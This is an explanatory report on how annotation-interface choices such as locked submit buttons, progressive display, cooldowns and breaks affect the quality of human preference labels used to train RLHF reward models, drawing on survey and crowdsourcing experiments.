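# How the design of annotation interfaces affects the quality of human preference labels

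## How preference labels are collected and how their quality is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments about which of several outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, most people can tell a good summary from a poor one, but few could define "good summary" precisely enough for a computer to optimise it. Developers pay annotators to compare outputs, then record each answer as a preference label and train on the labels.

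Annotators make these choices on a screen whose designer decides how the responses are arranged, whether the instructions stay in view, how soon the submit button works, and whether an annotator can go back and change an answer. Any of these decisions might affect what annotators notice and how much they hurry. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes interface design as closer to an art than a science, since few people have studied the effects of small changes to the screen.

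### From a prompt to a reward model

A comparison consists of one prompt and two or more responses to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for its InstructGPT models. Most prompts came from users of OpenAI's own service, and a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields a label for every pair of responses, which means six labels for four responses and 36 for nine. Other developers show only two responses and ask annotators to rate their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. Developers often reduce these ratings to "A" or "B" before training.

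Preference labels record very little of the annotator's judgment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each clip one or two seconds long. The researchers discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare. For each remaining pair, they stored both clips and two weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the annotator thought them equally good. These records do not show whether the annotator compared the clips carefully or clicked without watching them.

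The developers then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the derivation, each response has a positive "strength", and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r gives

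P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. Read backwards, the gap is the log odds that an annotator will prefer A. Training looks for the rewards under which the recorded labels are most probable, by minimising −log P(chosen response preferred) averaged over all comparisons. Finally the developers train the chatbot itself to produce responses that score well. Whatever the reward model absorbed from the labels, including the annotators' mistakes, becomes part of the target.

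### What careless labels do

Suppose attentive annotators would prefer A to B with probability p, and slips of attention flip a share e of the labels at random. A is then recorded as the winner if the annotator prefers A and the label is not flipped, or if the annotator prefers B and the label is flipped.

recorded probability = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, this comes to 0.74. One wrong label in five therefore cuts the reward gap by more than half, from ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05.

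Rearranging the formula shows that the recorded probability's distance from 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. As long as e is below one half, A stays ahead of B, but by a smaller margin. Even if A is so much better that no attentive annotator would choose B, the recorded probability cannot exceed 1 − e. With e = 0.2, the learned gap cannot exceed ln 4, about 1.39, so overwhelming preferences look like moderate ones. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers uniformly at random, which makes e 0.05 because half of those answers will be right by luck. They reasoned that people keep some constant chance of error however different the two clips are.

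*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately corrupted labels in real datasets, and its results agree with the arithmetic. Reward models kept nearly all their accuracy until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, though their confidence in the better response drifted towards 0.5. A developer who knew e could correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one such correction, which divides by 1 − 2e and so is undefined at e = 0.5, where the labels are pure noise.

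Nobody knows the error rate e with any certainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts it between 5% and 20% for most real data, whereas *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 3.58% for HelpSteer, 38.97% for HH-RLHF and 47.77% for SHP, which are all public datasets with human labels. A label that such a method flags as noise may instead reflect a minority preference. The error rate also probably varies between comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats flips as accidental errors by annotators whose judgment is sound but who are, for instance, distracted, and the probability of a flip depends on the content and on how the two responses relate.

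Errors that lean in one direction can reverse the measured preference. Suppose that in 20% of comparisons a hurried annotator picks the longer response without reading either one. A short response that careful readers prefer 60% of the time will then win only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the labels. If the same share of labels were flipped at random instead, the short response would still win 56%. Collecting more labels through the same interface overcomes random errors, but it makes directional errors worse because the reward model predicts the wrong preference with more confidence.

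Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue more generally that independent disturbances centred on a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, while a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation and enters the reward model. Their paper is a hypothesis paper with no experiment, and it focuses on stress as the condition annotators share, but all annotators on a project also share an interface. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, describe a 2017 case from OpenAI in which the learned reward missed the intended behaviour because annotators could not judge depth from a two-dimensional video. Adding more annotators would not have fixed this problem if they had watched the same video.

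It remains unsettled how much more harm systematic labeling errors do in practice than random ones. In one simulation from *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a small language model trained directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, ranked 63.3% of comparisons correctly. Accuracy was 62.9% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random, but 54.3% when 20% were flipped according to response length, not far above the 50% expected by chance. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found instead that three kinds of simulated noise did about equal harm at equal rates. The two results may be compatible. A model can learn to favor responses by length, so errors that follow length teach it a consistent pattern. Noise that doesn't follow a feature the model can learn may act like random flipping, however it is generated.

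### Five yardsticks

Label accuracy is the share of labels that match a reference answer. Preference questions have no obvious reference answer, so some studies use tasks with a known score. Christiano and colleagues ran part of their study with a synthetic annotator that always chose the clip with the higher game reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a driving game with explicit rules: minus 1 for every move, plus 1 for a coin, and plus 50 for reaching the goal. Even in this game, "better" is ambiguous, since one stretch of driving can earn more points while another shows better decisions.

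Where no score exists, researchers rely on experts or consensus. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) combines existing ground-truth answers with expert judgments, and *RMB* (2024) built its reference set from comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. Requiring consensus leaves out the contested comparisons, where attention probably matters most.

Expert references are noisy too. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which studied summaries of Reddit posts, reports that annotators matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, while the researchers matched one another only 73% of the time. Agreement among the researchers reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. A noisy reference makes improvements in accuracy look smaller than they are. If the reference is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the annotators',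 a rise in true accuracy from 90% to 95% will raise measured agreement only from 78% to 81.5%.

Agreement is the rate at which different annotators give the same label to the same item. It is popular largely because it requires no reference labels. If two annotators each have accuracy a and make independent errors, they agree on a binary choice with probability a² + (1 − a)², because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. For example, two annotators who are each 80% accurate agree 68% of the time. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 84% if their errors were independent.

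Annotators' errors may well not be independent. Two annotators who always pick the longer response will always agree, but they will be right only as often as the longer response is better. The Reddit project offers weak evidence of shared errors. A single annotator matched the researchers 72% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three annotators should have matched them about 81% of the time, but it matched them only 77% of the time, presumably because some comparisons are hard for everyone. The project usually collected only one label per comparison, so in most cases no other annotator could outvote a careless click.

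Agreement also depends on the task and on which annotations the developers keep. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with paid annotators on 38% of sentiment items and 46% of summaries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the annotators were choosing among four options, so chance agreement was 25%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2* (2024), the developers collected up to five annotations per item, kept the three that agreed best, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. Kappa for helpfulness scores reached 0.706. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for preferences derived from the same project's scores. The two numbers measure slightly different things, but filtering clearly raises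 agreement whether or not annotators read more carefully. Choosing easy pairs also raises it. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that agreement mostly reflects the gap in quality between the responses, and that a team that maximises agreement may collect comparisons from which a model can learn little.

Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again. It detects random mistakes but not errors the annotator makes every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and whose labels are therefore perfectly consistent but measure the wrong thing. Labels with low self-consistency can also be skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators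 rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. This is a correlation from a rating task, but it suggests that unreliable annotators' ratings may be systematically higher or lower than those of reliable annotators, rather than scattered evenly around them.

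The revision rate is the share of labels that annotators change after first giving them. On its own, it does not measure label quality. If annotators revise 10 of 100 labels, correcting six errors and introducing four, accuracy rises by only two percentage points. A low rate could mean that the first answers were good or that annotators were reluctant to recheck them.

Time per label is the easiest thing to measure, and it varies widely. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per answer, while those who compared long, sourced answers for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that looked things up in a web browser, took about ten minutes. Speed is only a limited guide to attention. In *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, Rettig and Blom hid an unusual instruction in a question text in the November 2018 wave of a German online panel to see who had read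 it. Fast answers were strongly associated with inattention, but any fixed cutoff would have misclassified fast readers. A long time doesn't prove care either, because the annotator may have taken a break.

### Why annotators cut corners

Satisficing means giving the first acceptable answer to save effort instead of looking for the best one. Rettig and Blom summarise the standard account, which the survey researcher Jon Krosnick set out in 1991. To answer well, people must understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and choose the option that matches it. In weak satisficing, people do all four steps carelessly. Strong satisficing means going straight from a superficial reading to an answer that looks reasonable, and online, people can skip the reading altogether. An annotator comparing two responses might satisfice weakly by skimming both and choosing the one with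 the better opening, or strongly by pressing "A" every time.

Paid annotators have reasons to do this. The RMB annotators were paid per annotation, so anyone who halved the time per label would double their hourly income. The Reddit project paid by the hour, which removes that incentive, but careful reading is still tiring. Higher pay does not reliably improve quality. Kaufmann and colleagues cite studies of labelling work in which higher wages increased the number of labels but not their quality, and others in which performance bonuses did not improve quality. They also knew of no study that had measured satisficing or similar biases in RLHF itself, so the case for its importance there rests largely on surveys.

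Haste is unlikely to be the whole problem. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and they suspect that some annotators have no settled preference to report. An interface that slows people down can only be expected to repair the errors that come from hurry or from missing something on the screen. Designers have several ways to try:

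- Forced delays, either a minimum viewing time, during which an item is visible but the annotator cannot yet answer or submit, or a cooldown, an enforced wait between one label and the next.
- Persistent guidelines, which stay visible next to the item throughout the task.
- Single-item display, with one item or one question about it per screen.
- The layout of the responses, including progressive display, in which the parts of the page appear one after another and the answer buttons come last.
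- A chance, or a request, to revise a label after giving it.

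## Minimum viewing times and locked submit buttons

A minimum viewing time is the most direct remedy for haste, and it is easy to add. Wharton's *Protect Qualtrics Surveys from Bots* notes that Qualtrics, a common survey package, already has timers that can delay the move to the next page. Two experiments tested whether such delays improve answers. Kapelner and Chandler ran one in 2010 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues ran a larger one in Mexico, reported in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down* (2014). Both tested web surveys rather than preference labeling, so their results apply only partly here.

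### Three ways to hold back an answer

With a locked button, the whole page appears at once, but the button that leads to the next page does nothing until a timer runs out. Kapelner and Chandler put a spinning graphic on the button during the wait. In the Mexican version, respondents saw nothing unusual unless they clicked "Next" before the minimum time was over. If they did, a pop-up window appeared with a message that they had not spent enough time on the question and a request to read it carefully. When they closed it, they saw a clock in place of the button until the time was up.

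Progressive display shows a page in blocks, starting with any introduction, then the question, the answer options and finally the "Next" button. In a grid of items, each new row appears only after the respondent has answered the row above. On a comparison screen, the equivalent would be to show the prompt, then the responses, then the answer buttons.

Fading text goes further by revealing the words gradually. Kapelner and Chandler's version, "Kapcha", ran at 250 words a minute.

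The three designs can impose the same wait, as they did in Mexico, but they differ in what an annotator can do during it. With a locked button, an annotator can settle on an answer after two seconds and look at something else for the remaining minute. With blocks, the annotator has nothing to click until the options appear. Fading text also prevents the annotator from jumping to the last line.

### What the case for a delay assumes

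The argument for a minimum viewing time has four premises:

1. Fast answers are worse than slow ones.
2. Speed causes some of the harm and does not merely accompany it.
3. People use the enforced wait to read.
4. The gain in quality exceeds the loss from irritation and abandonment.

Revilla and colleagues base the argument on incentives. Satisficing normally saves a respondent both effort and time. A minimum viewing time removes the saving in time, because someone who picks an answer at random has to wait as long as someone who reads. Satisficing still saves effort, so it becomes less attractive but not pointless. By this reasoning, a lock should reduce satisficing more among annotators paid per label than among those paid by the hour.

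### Are fast answers worse?

In surveys, faster responses are usually of lower quality. Revilla and colleagues cite three studies that found this link. Malhotra (2008) found that faster respondents were more prone to choose the first option, mainly if they had little education. Zhang (2013) found that faster respondents more often gave the same answer to every item in a battery, which survey researchers call straight-lining. Revilla and Ochoa (2013) found lower quality at higher speeds even after controlling for other possible causes.

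With preference labels, the time a person needs also depends on how easy the choice is. If one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, a careful annotator may need only a few seconds. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that faster responses often indicate stronger preferences, and proposes a way to train reward models on that signal. Response time could show how strong a preference is, which an ordinary label leaves out, without extra work for the annotator.

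Their method first sorts comparisons into groups within which times are comparable, for instance all the comparisons by one annotator. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to predict larger reward gaps for comparisons nearer the top. To do this, it treats the ranking as a series of picks, in which a comparison with reward gap s is picked next with probability

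P(picked next) = exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over everything not yet picked)

A dummy entry with a gap fixed at 0 always comes last, which pushes every real gap above zero. In an illustration from the paper, four comparisons answered in 1.2, 1.7, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds have gaps of 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The fastest has about a 41% probability of being picked first. For a group with only one comparison, whose gap is s, the formula becomes exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

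In tests on artificial data, this method matched the accuracy of standard training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from the timing. But the researchers had simulated these times using formulas that link speed to strength of preference. In their test on language models, they used agreement between annotators as the signal of strength instead. The results show that a reward model can exploit response times that follow these formulas, but not how closely real annotators' times follow them.

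A lock destroys much of this signal. If an annotator would have answered three comparisons in 20, 50 and 120 seconds, a 60-second lock will make the logged times about 60, 60 and 120, erasing the difference between the first two. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues' method can handle ties by putting tied comparisons into separate rankings, but a comparison left alone in its ranking contributes only an ordinary Bradley-Terry label. The method therefore gets closer to standard training as the lock delays more answers.

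A developer could preserve some of the information by locking only the submit button and logging when annotators first select a response. However, annotators who know they must wait anyway have little reason to select promptly, so the logged times would not be fully comparable to times from an unlocked screen.

The survey findings and the preference-strength findings can both be true. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues warn that response times are noisy and also reflect the annotator's usual speed and the complexity of the task, so they compare times within each annotator. A uniform minimum time delays both annotators who rush through every comparison, who are plausibly satisficing, and those who are quick on only a few, which they probably found easy.

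### Does slowing people down improve their answers?

A link between speed and poor answers does not prove that speed causes them. Bored respondents may both hurry and answer badly, and a timer that holds them on the page will not stop them being bored. Randomly assigning the delay can separate the two explanations, because bored and interested people are then equally likely to get it.

Kapelner and Chandler compared an ordinary survey with two other versions, one with a locked button and one with text that faded in. According to the summary by Revilla and colleagues, both had some positive effect on quality, but both also made more people quit. The fading text had the larger effect in each case. Both versions held people for the same length of time, so the fading text's extra benefit must have come from the way the words appeared.

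The Mexican experiment extended this design. Its participants belonged to an online panel run by Netquest, a fieldwork company that employed two of the four authors. Between 5 and 19 December 2013, they took an 87-page survey on topics including drinks and car brands. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups of 200 to 250 people: two control groups and two groups for each of the three designs.

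The minimum time for a page was the time needed to read its text at 250 words a minute, plus one second for each item to answer and one second to click "Next". This came to about 14 minutes over the whole survey. Everyone in one group of each pair had this fixed speed, while participants in the other group first took a reading test, in which a text faded in at 250 words a minute and they could ask for a slower or faster speed. After up to three attempts, they answered a question about the text. Anyone in a treatment group who got it wrong, or who reported being unable to read the text, had their speed cut by a further 50 words a minute.

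The test was meant to spare fast readers an unnecessary wait, but it lengthened the wait for most people. Of the 965 people who took the test and finished the survey, only 42% accepted 250 words a minute at the first attempt, and about 55% found it too fast. After the adjustments, 73% had a speed below 250. Even at the speed they had chosen, only 63% answered the question correctly. Revilla and colleagues suggest that reading skills may be lower in Mexico than in the United States, where Kapelner and Chandler worked, or that people were not used to letters that fade in. If the second explanation is right, the test underestimates how fast people read static text.

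The table below shows the main results. In each cell, the first figure is for the fixed-speed group and the second is for the group that took the reading test.

| | Control | Locked button | Blocks | Fading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time, minutes | 22.7 / 22.0 | 32.6 / 38.7 | 33.3 / 39.2 | 34.3 / 36.3 |
| Followed a hidden instruction, % | 24.2 / 29.7 | 33.8* / 35.7 | 3.2* / 4.4* | 7.9* / 4.0* |
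| Straight-lined at least one battery, % | 10.4 / 11.7 | 7.6 / 6.6* | 6.3 / 4.0* | 2.9* / 4.4* |
| Mean inconsistency, in scale steps | 15.2 / 14.8 | 12.3* / 12.6 | 11.7* / 11.5* | 13.5 / 13.2 |
| Complained about speed, % | 8.1 / 4.8 | 28.8 / 41.2 | 32.3 / 29.5 | 40.5 / 36.4 |
| Abandoned the survey, % | 34.6 / 30.1 | 39.8 / 46.8* | 30.4 / 29.5 | 31.3 / 33.0 |

An asterisk marks a difference from the matching control group that is significant at the 10% level. This threshold is lenient, since about one comparison in ten would get an asterisk by chance even if there were no real differences. The rows for time and complaints have no significance tests.

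All three designs slowed people down by more than the minimum times required. About 38% of people in the control groups finished within 20 minutes, compared with fewer than 1% in any treatment group. The median time with a fixed-speed lock was ten minutes longer than in the control group, although people with the lock clicked too early only 17 times on average. The minimum time averaged about ten seconds a page, so waiting out 17 typical pages would have added less than three minutes. Some people may have chosen to read more slowly. Others may have learned to expect the delay and waited without clicking. The fastest people may also have quit, which would raise the median among those who remained.

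The locked button modestly reduced both straight-lining and inconsistency. The inconsistency score, the experiment's closest measure to self-consistency in preference labels, came mainly from 16 questions about drinks that were asked twice, the second time with the scale reversed. Each step between a person's two answers to the same question added one point, and three pairs of opposite statements about cars added a few more. The average score fell from about 15 points to 12 or 13, but the median barely changed, which indicates that the treatments mostly reduced the number of very inconsistent people.

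The results on open questions are harder to interpret. People with the locked button wrote more when asked how to improve the survey (an average of 72 to 85 characters, compared with 51 to 59 in the control groups), but many of them complained about the speed. They also wrote somewhat more when asked to list the survey's topics, a question that didn't invite such complaints, but the difference was significant only after the reading test. In that same group, 3.2% gave a nonsense answer to the topics question, compared with 0.8% of the controls.

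Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute these improvements to the delay itself. First, anyone who clicked too early was told to read carefully, and that message might have improved attention without any wait. Second, the quality figures cover only people who finished. In the survey with a reading test, about 70 of every 100 people who started in the control group finished, compared with 53 of every 100 in the group with the locked button. The 70 included about eight straight-liners, and the 53 included between three and four. If five of the 17 additional people who left were straight-liners, the lock would have produced the whole drop in straight-lining without changing how anyone answered.

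### Do people read while they wait?

The most direct evidence comes from an instruction hidden in a large grid, which asked respondents to select every button in its row. 24% did so without the lock and 34% did with the fixed-speed lock, so the delay or the reprimand probably led some people to read more. About two thirds still did not follow the instruction, even though they spent at least as long on the page as the researchers thought was needed to read it.

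Designers of decision aids use the term "cognitive forcing" for techniques that interrupt snap judgments, such as a compulsory wait. A locked submit button is a weak form because it delays submission without preventing an early judgment. An annotator who prefers response A after reading its first line can spend the next minute reading B with an open mind, looking for reasons to stick with A, or answering messages in another window, and the timer records 60 seconds in each case.

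### Why progressive display did better

Of the three designs, Revilla and colleagues had the fewest objections to blocks, which reduced inconsistency in both versions of the experiment without causing more participants to drop out. Their explanation is that people have to read a question, understand it and then answer it, and that showing the parts in order separates these steps. People may be more likely to read the text when they have nothing to click.

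The main advantage of blocks over the locked button was that fewer people dropped out. The blocks group lost 30% of its participants and the locked-button group lost 47%, a difference far too large to be chance. More people may have stayed because blocks spread the wait over the page, whereas a locked button makes people wait after they have finished, with a clock and a reprimand to remind them. After the reading test, about 10 people in the blocks group straight-lined at least one battery, compared with about 14 in the locked-button group, a difference that could easily be chance. The blocks group gave better answers than the control group but lost about as many participants, so the improvement is unlikely to result from careless people dropping out.

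Part of the gain may not carry over to preference labels. Blocks and fading text both revealed grids one row at a time, which made it less convenient to click straight down a column, and a comparison with one question and two buttons has no column. Progressive display could still help there by getting annotators to read both responses before they choose, but the experiment did not test that. The straight-lining and consistency measures also partly count the same improvement twice, because less straight-lining automatically improves the consistency score. The scale was reversed between the two ratings, so someone who chose the leftmost option for all 16 drinks both times would be six steps off on each, or 96 steps in total.

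The experiment did show how progressive display can go wrong. With blocks or fading text, only 3% to 8% of people followed the hidden instruction, far fewer than in the control groups. The page design was almost certainly the cause. Respondents were supposed to choose five options in each of three columns, and the instruction was in the ninth row. The second column appeared as soon as they had chosen one option in the first, so they concluded that one was enough and moved on. People treat the arrival of the next part as a sign that they have finished the last one. On a comparison screen, answer buttons that appear before a slow reader has finished the second response could similarly suggest that they have read enough.

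### Irritation and abandonment

In the control groups, 5–8% of people complained about speed, compared with 29–41% in the treatment groups. Revilla and colleagues say that blocks drew fewer complaints, but this holds only for the groups that took the reading test. At the fixed speed, slightly more people complained about blocks than about the locked button. Fading text annoyed about as many people as the lock did, but hardly anyone left because of it, whereas Kapelner and Chandler had lost more workers to fading text than to the lock. The two studies may differ partly because MTurk workers can always switch to another paid job.

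The abandonment rate in a survey like this is probably a poor guide to how many annotators would quit a labelling project. The Mexican panel members faced the delay once, and Revilla and colleagues warn that people might not make the effort if every survey imposed a delay. An annotator who labels comparisons for weeks would face it hundreds of times. But contractors on a steady project have more to lose by leaving than survey respondents do, so they may stay and resent the delay, or find ways to fill the time.

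*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed MTurk workers and found that they regard minimum response times as biased and largely ineffective. The finding concerns workers' opinions rather than label quality, and a minimum response time can also mean that the requester rejects work submitted too quickly. Rejection is harsher than a locked submit button, because a fast and accurate worker learns of the rule only after losing the pay, whereas a visible timer shows the rule in advance. The same survey found that workers were frustrated by unexplained rejections.

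Developers can also remove careless annotators without slowing the others. In *CIG*, Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026) had people rate how much each contribution to a debate or community discussion added to what the group already knew. They recruited two annotators per session, brought in a third if the first two agreed too little, and then removed the outlier. They dropped 10 of 88 annotators. Replacing about one annotator in nine takes much less time than slowing all of them by 40% or more, as the delays in Mexico did. But filtering by agreement can remove careful people with unusual views, and it requires more than one label per item.

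### How long the lock should last

The rule from the Mexican experiment is easy to apply to comparisons. Two 200-word responses take 96 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Adding one second to answer and one to click makes the minimum 98 seconds. A 50-word prompt would add another 12 seconds.

A lock of 98 seconds would be too short for many people. At 200 words a minute, the most common speed after the reading test in Mexico, the same comparison takes 122 seconds, and at 150 words a minute it takes 162. The rule also allows time for only one reading and almost no thought. One second may be enough to report how often one drinks coffee, but an annotator comparing two long answers may need to check a claim in the first against the second. The lock would have made no difference to most of the *WebGPT* annotators, who needed about ten minutes per comparison.

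Raising the minimum until it suits slow readers would delay fast readers and anyone judging an easy comparison. It is therefore more defensible to set the minimum low enough that only people who cannot have read the text will notice it. At 400 words a minute, the fastest speed anyone reached in the reading test, two 200-word responses take 60 seconds to read. A lock of that length would prevent an annotator from submitting after five seconds and would rarely delay one who reads to the end.

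The minimum viewing time has to depend on the length of the text. With a flat 60-second minimum, an annotator who read two 50-word responses at a normal pace would then have to wait more than half a minute to submit. Two 400-word responses would take over three minutes to read, so the same minimum would let an annotator submit after only skimming them. For video clips, such as those used by Christiano and colleagues, the natural minimum is the time the clips take to play.

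The minimum viewing time should be based only on text that the annotator has not seen before. Chen and colleagues showed each contribution on the right of the screen, with a summary of the earlier discussion and the three preceding contributions on the left. The contributions that people rated averaged 86 to 89 words, which take about 21 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A timer based on all four contributions could run for about 84 seconds, most of it for text the annotator had read a moment earlier. Comparisons from a long conversation with a chatbot raise the same problem if each one repeats the history above the two new responses.

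## Pauses between items, breaks and upper time limits

During a cooldown, the interface withholds the next comparison for some seconds or minutes after the annotator submits a label, whereas a minimum viewing time applies before submission. In the strict form, the annotator has nothing to read or do while waiting. Annotators choose when to take a voluntary break, and a change of task gives them other work. A cap on labels per hour does not space the labels out. Under a cap of 30, an annotator could click through all 30 in five minutes and leave for the other 55, but a one-minute cooldown would spread the same labels over at least 29 minutes.

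A search found no controlled test of a cooldown between preference labels. The case for one relies on assumptions about why annotators make mistakes, and on experiments that used other tasks and less strict pauses.

### What a cooldown might do

A pause between items may interrupt automatic clicking, since an annotator who has pressed "A" six times in a row may have stopped reading. Alternatively, attention may wear down over a session, and rest may restore it.

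Automatic clicking and fatigue should produce different patterns of error. If annotators are clicking automatically, errors should come in streaks of fast labels, which can start in the first few minutes, and even a short pause should help. If they are tired, errors should become more common as the session goes on, and accuracy should jump after each break and then fall again. A pause near the start would achieve little, and a long rest would help more than a short one. A developer could mix in some comparisons with known answers and check for both patterns before requiring pauses.

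A cooldown does less than a minimum viewing time to remove the incentive to rush. Suppose a careful annotator takes 60 seconds per comparison and a careless one takes 10. With no delay, the careless annotator produces six times as many labels per hour. A 60-second minimum viewing time makes their output equal. With a 30-second cooldown instead, the careful annotator takes 90 seconds per label and the careless one takes 40, so the careless annotator still produces more than twice as many.

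### Do annotators get worse as they go on?

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) looked for fatigue in about nine million annotations that MTurk workers produced over three to nine months. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and others checked those questions and answers. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work, accuracy changed little from start to end. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checks. The checkers also became faster, from 4.5 seconds per judgment to under 3.4.

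To find satisficing, the researchers measured how often people reused their own wording. About 7% of those who wrote descriptions and 2% of those who wrote questions reused phrases that would suit almost any image. These phrases were true, so they could not be detected from the accuracy scores. The study has no estimate of satisficing for the checking task, because yes-or-no answers have no wording to reuse. That estimate would have been the most relevant here, since checking requires a quick choice between two answers and is the closest of the three tasks to preference labelling.

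The study by Hata and colleagues also provides little evidence about fatigue within a session, because it plotted accuracy against the share of a worker's total tasks completed, and most of these workers spread their tasks over weeks. If accuracy fell from 92% to 84% during every sitting and recovered overnight, the long-run average would stay at 88%. The workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, which an annotator on a fixed shift cannot do.

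In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers tested whether people do only as much as they must. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a checking task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on questions with known answers, and told only some of them their score and the requirement. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant effect of either factor. Most workers who knew they were falling short of the 96% requirement left instead of improving. Among people who wrote questions, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. If preference annotators' accuracy is as stable, developers would do better to identify careless annotators early than to make everyone wait.

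More recent studies add little direct evidence. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) had people classify 250 images in one sitting and reported no major fatigue effects, but they relied on the accuracy curves of five people per group. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) built a system that accounts for fatigue when assigning items to annotators, but simulated the annotators and assumed the 2% and 4% losses from fatigue. Fatigue is also a suspected cause of some results in a hate-speech labeling experiment that varied the number of questions per screen.

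### Short breaks and diversions

Even if fatigue does build up, a short break may not remedy it. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested breaks on MTurk with three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether two database entries referred to the same thing, and identifying the subject of an image. In each task, 30 people worked without breaks, 30 occasionally got a comic to read, and 30 occasionally got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. The researchers supplied at least an hour of work so that people would get bored, and kept pay equal across the groups.

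They mainly measured how much work people did before leaving, and the effects varied widely between tasks. Under the usual interpretation of their statistical model's coefficients, the comic multiplied the number of articles rated by about 4.6 and the game by about 3. For database entries, the comic multiplied output by about 2.8, but the game had no clear effect. For images, the game cut output by about half, and the comic had no clear effect. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that a break merely distracts people when each item is quick and needs little thought. With 30 people per group and six comparisons, the result for images (p = 0.042) could easily be due to chance.

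The paper describes slight improvements in accuracy and working time, but neither was statistically significant. Retention is a poor substitute for accuracy as a measure of label quality, because a bored annotator who stays for a comic may still label carelessly.

In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) tested two diversions, a dice game and a story told in instalments, on the same three tasks. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, the diversions came about every ten minutes and people could skip them. Both raised retention by 20% for Wikipedia ratings, and neither affected accuracy on any task. The team considered forced breaks but left them for future work.

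These experiments are only weak evidence about cooldowns. A comic is entertaining, whereas a cooldown gives annotators nothing to do, and the diversions came every ten minutes rather than after every label. A wait with nothing to do seems less likely than a comic to keep people working.

The best argument for compulsory rest is that people tend to rest too little when they can choose. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how long they needed to recover and returned to work too soon. Van der Veeken (2021), in *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing*, offered breaks to people doing tasks through a chat interface, and they took fewer than they said they preferred. That finding comes from a bachelor's thesis, and it would better support a compulsory break of several minutes every hour than a ten-second pause after each label.

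### Giving annotators less time

Some researchers have done the opposite and limited how long annotators can look at an item. In the doctoral thesis *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena studied relevance judgments, in which people decide how well a document answers a search query. The documents and queries came from TREC, a programme for evaluating search systems, and already had expert labels. Participants in the United States and India worked through CrowdFlower, a platform similar to MTurk.

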